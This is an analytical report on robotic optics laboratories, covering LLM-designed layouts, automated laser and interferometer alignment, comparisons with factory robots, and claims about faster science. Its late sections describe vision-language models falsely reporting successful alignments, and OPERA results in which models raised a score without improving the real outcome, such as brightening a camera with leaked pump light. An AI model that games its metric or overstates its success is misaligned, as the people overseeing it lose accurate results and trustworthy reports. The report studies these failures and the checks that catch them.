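To measure a photonic crystal's spectrum at many angles, the arm first built a simple spectrometer from a camera and a diffraction grating, which spreads light out by wavelength. It then picked up the crystal, a stack of thin layers that reflects some wavelengths and transmits others, and turned it step by step in a laser beam containing many colors. The crystal had eight alternating layers of silicon and silica, each 40 nanometers thick except the fifth, which was 110 nanometers thick so that it would trap light of certain wavelengths.

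Tilting such a stack shifts its transmission toward shorter wavelengths. In a simple model with an average refractive index of 2, a peak at 600 nanometers moves to about 568 when the stack turns by 40°. An error of 0.2° in the tilt would shift the peak by only 0.3 nanometers. The group recorded the full set of spectra and calculated the expected ones with standard simulation software. This is the only one of the five measurements with a detailed theoretical prediction to check against, although the text includes no measure of how well they agree.

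**Tuning a beam expander.** Two lenses with focal lengths of 60 and 125 mm widen a beam by a factor of 125/60, or 2.083, if they are 185 mm apart. Real lenses have some thickness and may sit off center in their housings, so the best distance has to be found by experiment. The robot placed the second lens, measured the beam's width, calculated which way to move the lens and tried again. Two runs that started on opposite sides of the expected position reached the same distance in about ten steps each.

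This task also suits the arm because a placement error of 0.5 mm matters little. With the camera 30 cm behind the second lens, moving the lens by 1 mm changes the beam's width by about 1.1 percent. But if the camera were 12.5 cm behind the lens, which is one focal length, moving the lens would not change the width, so the width could not guide the search.

The five measurements cover a good range of ordinary laboratory work, and known physics partly supports the M² and spectroscopy results. The measurements provide less evidence about reliability, because only the beam-direction test includes many repeats, and it repeated only the measurement, not the whole job from an empty table to a result.

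The group later used the same model of arm for a more demanding measurement, described in *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (Vaidya, Silva and colleagues, 2026). They measured the spin Hall effect of light, a tiny sideways shift that moves the two circular polarizations in opposite directions when a beam reflects or refracts. The measurement required exchanging and realigning parts. The software recorded the setup after each step, because two experiments that end with the same arrangement can still yield different data if they reached it through different steps. Users can run this laboratory remotely from a browser or a Python script, and the software rejects commands that would make the arm hit another part.

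### Comparison with people

Uddin and colleagues wrote in the abstract for a 2026 American Physical Society talk that the 2025 platform takes measurements "with consistency surpassing human operators". The same claim appears in the abstract of their revised preprint of November 2025, but not in the abstract published in *Science Advances*.

Leaving out a comparison with human operators was the right decision, because neither the preprint nor the article describes a trial in which people took the same measurements. The 230 beam-direction results show only how consistent the robot was, and the comparison with commercial M² instruments is between machines.

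Uddin and colleagues give only one figure for human performance, which is that a person typically needs more than 20 seconds to place a part. They say the robot is faster on average, even when it needs more than one attempt, but they don't report in the main text how many people they timed or how long the robot took. The journal version is more cautious than the May 2025 preprint, *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics*, which described the robot's average time as "significantly lower" rather than "lower".

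Even if the robot places parts faster than people do, this would save little time. Saving ten seconds on each of ten parts would save less than two minutes in total, and alignment usually takes much longer than placement. The group could test the claim about consistency by having several experienced people each measure the M² of the same beam repeatedly, then comparing the spread of their results with the robot's.

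### How a language model produced the layouts

The 2025 platform's designs came from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. The group fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on examples of four standard setups: the Michelson interferometer, the 4f system, the Mach-Zehnder interferometer and the Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a beam and recombines it at a second beam splitter. In a Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer, two single photons meet at a beam splitter.

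The group started with one reference layout of each. Software moved, rotated, resized and mirrored these to make thousands of variations, and discarded any that wouldn't fit on the table. It then paired each layout with a written request, so that the model could learn to turn words into coordinates.

The May 2025 preprint illustrates the process with a request for a Michelson interferometer that has a mirror at about (30 cm, 15 cm). The model's answer was a list of five items:

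| Item | Position (cm) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming laser beam | (30, 45) | 270° |
| Mirror | (30, 15) | 90° |
| Mirror | (15, 30) | 0° |
| Beam splitter | (30, 30) | 135° |
| Camera | (45, 30) | 180° |

The laser beam travels straight down the page, from (30, 45) to the beam splitter at (30, 30). Half continues down to the first mirror and half turns left to the second. Both halves return to the beam splitter and leave to the right, toward the camera. The angles have to be right as well as the positions. If the beam splitter were turned by 1°, the light would reach the second mirror about 5 mm off target.

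A separate program, which did not use a language model, checked that every part in a layout was within the arm's reach, that no two parts overlapped and that no beam crossed the base of the arm. When a layout failed, the language model had to try again. Doubling the size of the example while keeping the beam splitter in place would put the camera at (60, 30), 67 cm from the base and out of reach. Shrinking it to 40 percent would leave neighboring parts 6 cm apart, too close for their housings.

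### How often the layouts were valid

The first results were modest. *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* compares the fine-tuned model with two much larger general models, GPT-4o from OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason step by step.

| Method | Valid, no specific requests | Valid, with specific requests | Cost per valid layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B | 41.2% | 39.4% | $0.00012 |
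| DeepSeek-R1 with examples | 19.8% | 3.3% | $1.19 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 1.1% | 2.2% | $1.55 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0% | 1.1% | $0.82 |

By the November 2025 revision, the fine-tuned model's success rate had passed 80 percent. In the journal article, Uddin and colleagues reported a rate of about 80 percent for layouts with specific requests, based on 128 requests for each of the four setups. Exact requests had to be met to within 1 mm and 0.1°. They also replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2, which still did substantially worse than the fine-tuned model, even at its highest reasoning setting. They don't explain the improvement since May, but they describe an extra round of training on requests that varied in number and wording, which probably helped.

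The success rate applies to the model's first answer, before the checking program rejects any layouts. A model that is right 80 percent of the time needs an average of 1.25 attempts to produce a valid layout, and one that is right 3.3 percent of the time needs about 30. Both eventually produce a layout that passes, so the higher rate mainly saves time and money.

Training also took about 8,500 hours on A100 graphics processors, which would cost $17,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. At the preprint's price, that would buy about 14,000 valid layouts from DeepSeek-R1, more than a single laboratory would ever need. Fine-tuning makes more sense if many laboratories share the model, or if users don't want to wait for a slower one.

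### What the test left out

A layout counted as valid only if it matched, within a small tolerance, a moved, rotated, resized or mirrored version of one of the four reference layouts. The instructions also required the models to start from exactly one of the four. The test therefore measured whether a model could adapt a known design to a request, not whether it could invent one.

The check could reject a design that works. If one mirror of the example interferometer stood 5 cm farther from the beam splitter, the interferometer would still produce an interference pattern with an ordinary helium-neon laser. But assuming the reference has two equal paths, the layout would fail the check because its proportions would no longer match.

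Uddin and colleagues say openly that their goal is reliable layouts from a defined set of parts, not the discovery of new optical systems. This is a sensible starting point for a robot that has to work with real glass, but it weakens the case for using a language model to do the geometry. Apart from mirroring, a layout of this kind has only four adjustable quantities: two for position, one for rotation and one for size. Once the software knows which setup the user wants and where one part should go, a short conventional program can calculate the rest exactly. A language model would still be useful for interpreting the request. The group didn't test a general model that could write and run such a program, which might well have beaten all the others.

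The next step, turning the layout into robot code, was easier. Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic, received the list of parts and four ready-made functions, which started the system, picked up a part, placed a part and sent the arm to its home position. It wrote a program that called these functions in order. Because the functions controlled the arm's movements, Claude could misplace a part but could not send the arm along an arbitrary path. The group does not report an error rate for this step. A fixed script could have replaced Claude here, since the same sequence repeats for every part.

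*Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (2026) compares having a model write control code with having an agent operate optical devices directly, on tasks such as setting the power of a port in a communications device. In that work, a small local model wrote much better control code after fine-tuning on pairs of commands and matching code.

### Language models running optics experiments in 2026

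GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 all date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what language models can do now. The MIT group's later work uses much stronger models for a different task. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models align real experiments from camera images. The model received a picture and a written description of the task, but no numerical score. It then chose a movement and received the next picture.

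The group tried three setups, each from ten misaligned starting positions:

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson interferometer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Claude Sonnet 5: 10 of 10 |
| Two-mirror cavity | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Qwen3-VL 32B: 0 of 10 |
| Four-mirror relay | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |

In the interferometer, all three models brought the beams together near the center of the camera image, which was 1,920 pixels wide. The two beams' distances from the center added up to an average of 75 pixels for GPT-5.6 Sol, 161 for Gemini and 182 for Claude. GPT-5.6 Sol typically used 19 pictures. In a run that Lopez and colleagues describe in detail, it turned one knob at a time to find out which beam moved and how far. When the beams seemed to overlap, it moved each one away and back to check that they did.

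The cavity task was much like the angular optimization that Choi and colleagues tested, in which a faint secondary beam has to land on a bright primary one. The faint beam disappears both when the bright one hides it and when it leaves the picture. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol first misidentified a fixed background spot as the secondary beam, then corrected the mistake when the spot didn't move with the mirror. Gemini's failures mostly came from similar mistakes that it didn't correct.

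A run counted as a success if the knobs ended up within 500 motor steps of the right setting, or about 44° of rotation. On the relay's mounts, that much rotation tilts a mirror by about 0.19°. If the cavity's mount was similar, this standard is loose, since the hypothetical laser cavity described earlier needs its flat mirror aligned to within about 0.015°. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error of 266 steps would be a tilt of about 0.10°. It could roughly align a cavity, but a numerical method would still be needed to finish the alignment. The group's simulations support this, because Bayesian optimization ended up closer to the right setting in the cavity than the language model did.

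The relay was harder for a numerical method. Four mirrors guide the beam around a rectangle of about 20 by 28 cm, and a camera at the end records nothing if any mirror sends the beam too far off course. In every run, the first picture was blank. The models had the robotic arm move the camera back to the start of the path, then aligned one mirror after another as the camera moved forward. Nobody had told them to work in this order. In simulation, Bayesian optimization never got the beam past the third mirror.

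That comparison overstates the models' advantage, because the optimization had to work with a camera fixed at the end of the path. A programmer who knew the problem would have the optimization align one mirror at a time, as Choi and colleagues did in the laser build. The models deserve credit for coming up with this plan themselves. In the other two tasks, they had plenty of help from written instructions that explained how to identify a beam and how to check the final alignment.

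The models were worse at detecting their own failures. GPT-5.6 Sol reported success in all 30 of its runs and was wrong in two. In one of those, it misidentified a diffuse red glow as the beam at the first camera position and did not correct the error before the run ended. Gemini wrongly reported success in four cavity runs, and Qwen3-VL in all ten. A laboratory that ran such a model unattended overnight would need a separate test of the result, such as the threshold measurement that confirmed the robot-built laser.

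Giving a model a numerical score doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the steps in three kinds of optics experiment: shaping a beam, measuring an object's surface with projected patterns, and interferometry. Most tests ran in digital twins, which are simulations matched to real instruments. When the models received only a score, 24 to 39 percent of their decisions raised it without improving the actual result. When they also received separate checks of the physical conditions, such as whether light was falling outside the target area, the share fell to between 0.9 and 1.9 percent.

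Similarly, in a laser cavity, a model scored only on camera brightness might raise its score by letting more pump light leak through the filter. Checks on the wavelength, the beam's shape and the threshold would catch this. In tests on 270 problems, models with such checks reached their targets and stayed there 76 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 60 percent for four simpler strategies. Xu and colleagues then transferred some of the resulting procedures to three real instruments.

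Progress on design is harder to judge. *LensDesigner* (2026) presents a language-model agent that designs imaging lenses and reports better success rates than earlier optimization and deep-learning methods, especially on difficult lenses. But choosing the curves and spacing of glass elements inside a lens differs from arranging parts on a table. *QuOptLab* (November 2026) is closer to that task. Its agent decides how to change a quantum optics experiment and what to measure next, but it works in a virtual laboratory and starts from a supplied setup. In a stronger test of design, a model would receive a goal and a set of parts but no reference layout, and the robot would build whatever the model proposed.

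## Comparison with other automated optics systems

Vaidya says that "no one has built a full system" that starts with no setup and ends with a fully aligned one. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a full system. Software has aligned optical parts for decades, and factory robots have placed and aligned the parts of small lasers. But most research laboratories have automated only alignment. A person builds the experiment and attaches motors, which the software then controls.

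Some early automated alignment systems followed fixed rules. In 1987, Gabler and colleagues aligned an optical fiber by finding the strongest signal along each of three axes in turn. In 1993, a NASA group trained a small neural network on a person's corrections, but it performed worse than a person. In 1997, the VIRGO gravitational-wave project wrote a reliable procedure for its own type of interferometer, but other laboratories could not easily adapt it to their interferometers.

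### Learning to align an interferometer

In *Interferobot*, Sorokin, Ulanov and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning instead. A program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to favor the actions that lead to high rewards. Their agent aligned a Mach-Zehnder interferometer that people had already built. Motors could tilt one mirror and the second beam splitter, each about two axes. At every step the agent chose one of these four axes, a direction and one of three tilt sizes (1, 5 or 10 percent of the largest allowed angle). These choices gave 24 possible actions, and doing nothing was the 25th.

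The agent used only camera images. Another mirror moved back and forth by less than a micrometer, and the camera took 16 pictures during each cycle. If the beams meet at an angle, the interference stripes drift as this mirror moves, and the direction of the drift shows which way to correct the angle.

The group measured alignment by the visibility,

V = (I_max − I_min)/(I_max + I_min),

where I_max and I_min are the highest and lowest total brightness during a cycle. If the brightness ranges from 1 to 99, V is 0.98. For ideal beams,

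V = exp(−d²/2r²) × exp(−k²α²r²/8),

where d is the distance between the centers of the beams, α is the angle between them in radians, r is their radius and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. The beams were red, with a radius of 0.95 mm. An offset of 0.2 mm between parallel beams reduces V only to 0.98, but an angle of 0.006° between centered beams reduces it to 0.89. If the beams are three radii apart, V is about 0.01 at best, so the visibility is almost useless as a guide at the start. The laser cavity has the same problem.

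The agent therefore needed the pictures to guide its actions and a reward that still rose near the end, when V barely changes. The group used V − ln(1 − V) − 1, which rises from about 2.9 to 3.9 as V improves from 0.95 to 0.98.

Training took 5 million steps in a simulation, or about ten hours on one graphics card. The real interferometer supplied only 0.37 observations per second, so the same training on it would have taken about five months. To prepare the agent for real equipment, the group randomly varied the simulated beam's width and brightness, the camera noise and the timing of the pictures.

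The agent's highest visibility in each run averaged 0.983 over 100 runs on the real interferometer. By the same measure, a skilled person averaged 0.972 in 18 runs with a keyboard and 0.968 in 16 runs with the knobs. The agent's visibility rose and fell during a run because it often deliberately misaligned one part and then compensated with the other. The person using the knobs improved the alignment slightly faster at first but fell behind during fine-tuning.

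Makarenko, Sorokin and colleagues (2021), in *Aligning an optical interferometer with beam divergence control and continuous action space*, made the task harder by adding two lenses to one path, so the agent also had to match the beams' widths and how fast they spread. It had five controls (four tilts and the position of a lens) and could adjust all of them at once by any amount within their limits.

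Early corrections in this task need to be hundreds of times larger than late ones. The group therefore converted the agent's output, a number a between −1 and 1, into a movement of 1000^(|a|−1) times the largest allowed. An output of 1 gives the full movement and 0.5 gives about 3 percent of it, so the agent has many outputs for small adjustments. This conversion mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. The new algorithm alone reached an average visibility of 0.83, below the older agent's 0.92. With the conversion it reached 0.95, and with extra random variation in the simulated path lengths it reached 0.98.

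Training took 26 hours, again in simulation. The group then compared the new agent with a person and with the older agent, which had been retrained to control the lens as well. The times below are presumably in seconds.

| Visibility to reach | New agent | Older agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 56 (0% failed) | 99 (7.6%) | 94 (0%) |
| 0.95 | 75 (0% failed) | 116 (7.6%) | 104 (0%) |
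| 0.98 | 120 (4% failed) | 156 (10.6%) | 130 (10%) |

The new agent reached a fairly good alignment much faster than the person did, but at the strictest threshold it was only 10 seconds faster. It also failed less often at that threshold, in two of 50 runs compared with one of ten for the person, though this difference could easily be chance. The person's results come from a single expert. Even so, both papers compare the machine with a person on the same equipment, which Choi and colleagues did not do for their laser.

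### Training on the equipment itself

A simulation is useful only if someone can model the experiment well enough. *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (Richtmann, Schmiesing et al., 2024) describes an agent that needed no simulation because it was trained entirely on the real experiment. The agent used four motors to guide a laser beam into an optical fiber. It had to learn to cope with the motors' imprecision, since the same command did not always produce the same movement.

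Training took from 20 hours to nearly four days, and the agents learned to get 90 percent of the light into the fiber, which a human expert could also do, but more slowly. In the published version, a newer learning algorithm, CrossQ, coupled the light fastest and needed half the training time.

Days of training can be worthwhile in a laboratory that realigns the same fiber every morning, but would be a serious drawback for a robot that builds different experiments from day to day, because each new arrangement might need more training. This is a good reason for Choi and colleagues to use Bayesian optimization, which starts fresh each time and needed only five or six trials to align a mirror in their test.

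A group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh divided the learning into smaller tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Laser Optics with Kinematic Mounts* (2024), one agent brings a beam to a first aperture, and another guides it through both that aperture and a second one. The paper reports physical tests of the first agent in various configurations, but only simulations of the second.

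In 2025, Burkhardt, Schmähling and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization in *Active Alignments of Lens Systems with Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to position a set of two or three lenses over a camera sensor, as in a camera factory. Each set had different random errors in lens placement, so the software could not memorize one correct position. It had to match a reference pattern using only the sensor's image.

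The trained agent reached its target in fewer than ten steps on average in all six versions of the task, each with 100 simulated cases. It beat Bayesian optimization even though the group narrowed that method's search to about 8 percent of the space the agent had to cover. But training took 1.5 million steps and about five days on a powerful graphics processor, and the group never tested the agent on real lenses. The result suggests that a factory aligning thousands of similar cameras should consider training an agent, but it is much less relevant to a laboratory that aligns a particular cavity once.

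### Aligners that need little or no training

In *Three Approaches to the Automation of Laser System Alignment* (2024), Robb, Risbridger and colleagues, also from Heriot-Watt, examined how much effort automation takes to set up. They used three methods to automate the standard task of sending a beam through two apertures with two mirrors.

For the first, they collected 1,000 random knob settings, discarded 375 because the first aperture had blocked the beam, and trained a neural network on the rest to predict the mirror positions from where the beam landed. The network accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation in those settings, but this was measured on its training data, so it is weak evidence of how well the network would align a new beam.

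For another version, the group watched five experts do the job by hand. All five used the near-and-far method described at the start at least part of the time, and the fastest finished in 80 seconds. The group then programmed that method. The last version calculated the corrections from a mathematical model of the setup. Both versions needed fewer measurements than the neural network, but building them required understanding how experts work or how the optics behave.

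The number of measurements needed can differ greatly. With ideal knobs, five readings would be enough to calculate the correction, one at the start and one after turning each of the four knobs. The neural network's 1,000 samples would take almost 17 hours if each reading took a minute.

Other aligners start from a setup that a person has already roughly aligned. Robb and colleagues describe the Raspberry Pi auto-aligner, which is controlled by a small, cheap computer of that name. After a person gets some light into a fiber by hand, the aligner uses stepper motors and a statistical model like the one in Bayesian optimization to improve the signal and keep adjusting it. In his 2025 MIT thesis, Vel built mirrors driven by small servo motors and used measurements and a simulation of the fiber to design a fast search.

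The system most similar to MIT's fine-adjustment tool may be a student project at the University of Central Florida, described in *Automatic Laser Cavity Adjustment and Beam Profiler System* by Bowman, DeSantis and colleagues. The students attached two hobby motors to the knobs of a laser's out-coupler, using 3D-printed rings that fit knobs of different sizes. A third motor swung the whole mount from side to side, because the students had found by hand that a wide sweep was one of the best ways to find laser light. Once a power meter detected the light, the software tried to increase its power and improve the beam's shape. The students reported M², a measure of beam quality, as an estimate because they measured it from a single camera position. The MIT robot also clips motors to the knobs and sweeps an angle before fine-tuning, but it places the mirrors too.

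### Robots that also place the parts

Laser manufacturers have a strong reason to automate assembly because it accounts for much of a laser's cost. Laser Focus World's *Assembly of high-power laser diodes is automated for the first time* (2009) covers a German project that reported fully automating the assembly and adjustment of high-power diode lasers. *Swiss collaboration yields novel, automated micro‐optic assembly technique* describes a robot from Leica Geosystems and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. The robot, which Leica used in production, places optical parts about 2 mm across, aligns them using cameras and solders them in place.

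The strongest precedent for the MIT laser comes from Aachen, Germany. *Self-optimizing approach for automated laser resonator alignment* (Brecher, Schmitt and colleagues, around 2011) describes robots that place and align the cavity mirrors of a miniature laser called MicroSlab. Like the MIT laser, MicroSlab has a neodymium-doped crystal between an in-coupler and an out-coupler. Three industrial robots carried the parts, cameras and sensors. The robots were too imprecise to align a mirror, so the group gave them a small manipulator that could tilt it in steps of 0.0003°.

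The procedure went as follows:

1. The system aligned a weak reference laser with its own reflection from the front of the crystal.
2. A robot placed the in-coupler. The software compared the camera image with a stored image of the reference beam, calculated the mirror's tilt from the distance between the reflections and corrected it. The system then fixed the mirror to the base.
3. The system aligned the out-coupler in the same way.
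4. With the laser switched on, the manipulator tilted the out-coupler through an X-shaped pattern of angles while a sensor measured the power. The software then searched around the best point.

Choi and colleagues used a similar method 15 years later. Both systems align the mirrors with reflections before the laser emits any light, use a stored image to pick out the right reflection, and finish by measuring the laser's output.

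Aligning a mirror by its reflections took the Aachen system 4 to 5 seconds and left an error of about 0.035°, compared with 0.1° by hand. It could correct a mirror that started about 2° off, ten times the MIT arm's typical error. But the laser lost a lot of power if the out-coupler was off by even 0.005°, so a final scanning step was essential. Two X-shaped scans of about two minutes each were usually enough, while a manual search took up to five minutes. The scans found the best angle from every starting point the group tried, although Brecher and colleagues don't give the number of attempts. A related paper, *Automated Alignment of Laser Resonators* (Brecher, Pyschny and Guerrero, 2011), expected further improvements to bring the whole alignment below five minutes.

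The crystal and the optics that shape the pump beam were already in place when this alignment began. The wider Aachen project went further, with software designed to measure and select components, plan the order of assembly and solder the parts to a plate. But it made one family of lasers, using flat, standardized parts that the group had designed for robots, and the mirrors stayed where the robots fixed them.

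Later factory systems became more flexible. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on APACOS, a European project, describes an assembly machine with exchangeable plates that let it make several products. Engineers can program its manipulator, cameras and other equipment in Python. On one plate, the project automated the alignment of two tiny optical parts that reshape the light from a row of diode lasers. For another manufacturer, it built a hand-operated station because a fully automated one was beyond the project's budget. It also assembled a red laser module, but the module's output into a fiber still fell short of what the manufacturer needed.

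Photonic packaging, which attaches fibers to optical chips, also suits automation well because a factory repeats the same connection many times. An assembly cell at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Production Technology picks up single fibers, positions them to within about a micrometer and tacks them to a chip or a glass plate. It can repeat a rotation to within 0.01°. The cell is far more precise than the MIT arm but handles a much narrower range of parts.

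Heriot-Watt's aims are closer to MIT's. National Robotarium's *£1.3m project investigates if robots can be used to build lasers* (2022) announced a three-year study of whether robots could take over the most repetitive steps of assembling and aligning lasers. *Automated Robotic Assembly of Laser Systems* (2023) sets out a plan to combine robots, machine learning and observations of human experts, but gives no results. The university's two 2024 papers, described above, cover aligning mirrors that people had already installed.

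### Comparing the systems

The table compares the main systems on the same points. The figures for the Burkhardt group come from a simulation.

| System | Who places the parts | Automated adjustments | Can the layout change? | Feedback | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokin and colleagues | People | 4 tilts | No | Camera images | Average best visibility of 0.983 in 100 runs |
| Makarenko and colleagues | People | 4 tilts, 1 lens position | No | Camera images | Visibility of 0.98 in 96% of 50 runs |
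| Richtmann and colleagues | People | 4 motors | No | Light through the fiber | 90% of the light coupled |
| Burkhardt and colleagues | None (simulation) | Position and tilt of one lens set | No | Simulated images | Target reached in under 10 steps |
| Brecher and colleagues | Robots place the mirrors | Position and tilt of each mirror | Within one laser design | Reflections, then laser power | Success in all attempts, number not given |
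| Choi and colleagues | Robot places all ten parts | Part positions, 4 mirror knobs | Yes, but a new experiment needs a new procedure | Camera images | Two successful builds, number of attempts not given |

The results in the last column cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The 90 percent figure is the share of light that entered a fiber, and the 96 percent figure is the share of runs that passed a threshold. An agent that coupled 90 percent of the light on every run would have a success rate of 100 percent with a 90 percent target and zero with a 95 percent target.

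Even success rates are hard to compare, because they depend on how success is defined. Makarenko's agent always reached a visibility of 0.95, but the same agent on the same equipment failed to reach 0.98 in 4 percent of runs. In the first interferometer, a visibility of 0.98 requires an angle of less than about 0.0025° between the beams, even if their centers coincide perfectly. Choi and colleagues reported ten successes in ten trials but gave no final angles, so readers can't check those runs against this standard.

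Each run of Sorokin's interferometer began with both beams on the camera, whereas the MIT build began with parts scattered over a table. A robot that has to find, grip and place ten parts has many more ways to fail before alignment begins. Step counts aren't directly comparable, because a step took under three seconds on Sorokin's interferometer and about half a minute when the MIT robot aligned its in-coupler.

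A fair test would run several methods on the same experiment, with the same starting errors and definition of success. Makarenko and colleagues did this for two agents and a person, and Burkhardt and colleagues did it in simulation. Testing complete builds this way would be harder, because another laboratory would need a robot that can handle the same parts.

### How far the claim of priority holds

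Vaidya's statement is too broad if taken literally, because factory robots had assembled and aligned diode lasers, which are also optical systems, by 2009. The Aachen robots also weaken the claim for laser cavities, although they started with the crystal already installed. Choi and colleagues cite automated photonic packaging and several of the learning agents, but not the Aachen work. They write that earlier systems often adjusted only a few motors in an already assembled setup, which is accurate for the agents but omits the robots most similar to their own.

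The claim is much stronger for free-space experiments on an ordinary optical table. A factory robot repeatedly builds the same kind of product, usually with permanent bonds, whereas the MIT robot can reuse its parts in a different experiment. Choi and colleagues cite only their own 2025 robot as a general-purpose platform for free-space optics. The work by other groups in 2025 and 2026 covered so far either aligns parts that people have installed or runs largely in simulation. This is good evidence for the claim but not proof, because companies and laboratories don't publish everything they build.

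Uddin and colleagues, from the same group, had already reported in 2025 that their robot built and aligned a Michelson interferometer "from scratch". If that counts as a full system, the 2025 platform has a better claim to be first than the 2026 robot that built the laser. The 2026 robot's advance was to build a more demanding device, using feedback from the beam to place parts as well as angle the mirrors, and to repair it afterward.

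The MIT system's advantage over factory robots also depends on how many different experiments it can build. The group's builds and measurements so far are more varied than those of the other systems compared here, but each is a small experiment. The system appears to be the first robot reported to build and align a laser cavity from loose, reusable parts on an optical table, although it hasn't yet been shown to build whatever optics experiment a user wants.

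## Predictions of faster science, set against robotic laboratories in other fields

The MIT group expects its robot to speed up research but hasn't yet reported a project that finished sooner because of it. The people making these predictions know the work well and have a stake in the system's success. Robotic laboratories in chemistry, materials science and biology have a longer record, which helps in judging how realistic the predictions are.

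### What the team expects

Soljačić says researchers spend "days or months" setting up an experiment by hand, then do the same for the next one. In Chu's article, he adds that a robot "isn't going to get bored" and can work around the clock all year, leaving scientists more time to develop theories and ideas. He expects science to progress much faster but doesn't estimate how much faster. Chu names solar cells, sensors, video displays and quantum technologies as fields where materials testing could speed up.

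The group also wants people outside MIT to use the robot. With the existing interface, users can quickly arrange parts on the table by dragging their icons, but dragging is too coarse for precise alignment, so users still need the alignment routines. If a window 1,000 pixels wide shows 1.2 meters of table, each pixel covers 1.2 mm, more than twice the arm's placement error.

The group is developing a cloud application through which scientists anywhere could submit either a protocol or a question for the robot to investigate. Users of the group's 2026 cloud laboratory can already run protocols. Answering a question is harder because the software would also have to design the experiment, and the 2025 platform could only adapt four known designs. The group had already mentioned remote operation and cloud laboratories in the abstract of its May 2025 preprint, *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space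 Optics*.

Remote users would also need people at MIT to mount any new part in a housing and put the users' samples on the table. NEWSru.co.il describes the system as an experimental laboratory with a limited set of components.

The boldest claim is in the technical paper, where Choi and colleagues write that their framework removes "the last remaining hurdle" to scalable laboratory automation in optics. But they still list improvements to make, including optical simulation, wireless charging and smaller housings. The last two affect whether the system can scale, so the claim is too strong. A fairer claim is that the group removed a major hurdle, since its earlier robot did little alignment using feedback from the beam.

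IAIFI, the institute that supports the project, is more careful about its scope. In its summary, IAIFI points out that the robot works on a structured bench with a well-understood type of cavity. The robot would need better perception and planning to work with complex interferometers, quantum photonic circuits or adaptive optics, in which a mirror changes shape to correct distorted light. IAIFI calls the gap between a robot-built laser cavity and an autonomous quantum optics laboratory "large".

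### How much time faster setup would save

Faster setup shortens only part of a project. If setup takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If setup takes 40 days of a 100-day project, making setup ten times faster cuts it to 4 days and the whole project to 64, a speedup of about 1.56 times. Even instant setup would leave 60 days of other work, which limits the speedup to about 1.67 times.

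| Share of time spent on setup | Gain if setup is 10 times faster | Gain if setup is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

Neither Chu nor Choi and colleagues say what share of a typical project goes to setup, and that share must vary widely. A laboratory might spend 5 days building an instrument and then half a day measuring each of 100 samples. Setup would then take only 9 percent of the time, and making it ten times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.09. A group that rebuilds its experiment every week would gain far more.

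Preparing for a robotic build also takes time. If researchers in the 100-day project needed 10 days to mount new parts and write a procedure, the gain would fall from 1.56 to 1.35. The robot would save more time in a second project, where they could reuse the parts.

A robot that is no faster than a person can still save time by working around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so the robot could in principle finish a task in less than a quarter of the time taken by someone who works 40 hours a week. In the same project, setup would shrink from 40 days to 9.5, making the whole project 1.44 times as fast. If the robot also handled 30 days of measurements, the project would be 2.14 times as fast.

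These figures assume that the robot never stops. If it instead worked through each eight-hour weekday with someone nearby, then ran alone for an average of six hours before a fault that only a person could fix, it would work 70 hours a week, since a fault on Friday night would stop it until Monday. The gain from automating only the setup would then be just 1.21. Soljačić's prediction therefore depends heavily on the robot's reliability at night.

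The formula also leaves out experiments that researchers may avoid because they would take a month to build, but might try if a robot could build them overnight. Soljačić's point about freeing scientists to pursue ideas is partly about this possible benefit, which a comparison of times for existing projects would not include.

### What robotic laboratories have delivered elsewhere

Chemists and materials scientists call a laboratory self-driving if software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers who build or use such systems, describes a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots made metal alloy powders, and the equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Scientists could inspect the software's model and edit it when it conflicted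 with their knowledge of chemistry. The team found a record-performing catalyst in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 by conventional methods.

Berkeley Lab reports a similar gain for AutoBot, which took a few weeks to find the best conditions for making metal halide perovskites, a family of materials used in experimental solar cells. The laboratory says manual work would have taken up to a year. Both results suggest gains of around tenfold, but nobody carried out the manual searches, so their times are estimates.

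Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed more formal comparisons. They use the acceleration factor,

AF = n_ref/n_AL,

where n_AL is the number of experiments the software needs to reach a given result and n_ref is the number a reference method needs. If random choices take 60 experiments and the software takes 10, the factor is 6. That was also the median in the studies they reviewed, which ranged from 1.3 to 100.

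The reference method was usually random sampling, which few scientists would choose. Only two of the 33 comparisons in the review's table involve people, and both give a factor of 1.3, the lowest in the table. Only seven of the 33 used new physical experiments for both methods, and the rest used old data or simulations.

In a larger comparison that was more favorable to the software, fifty expert chemists and an optimization program each tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction, using existing data. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but on average the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. Software does better in long searches with many variables, after the early stage where experience helps most.

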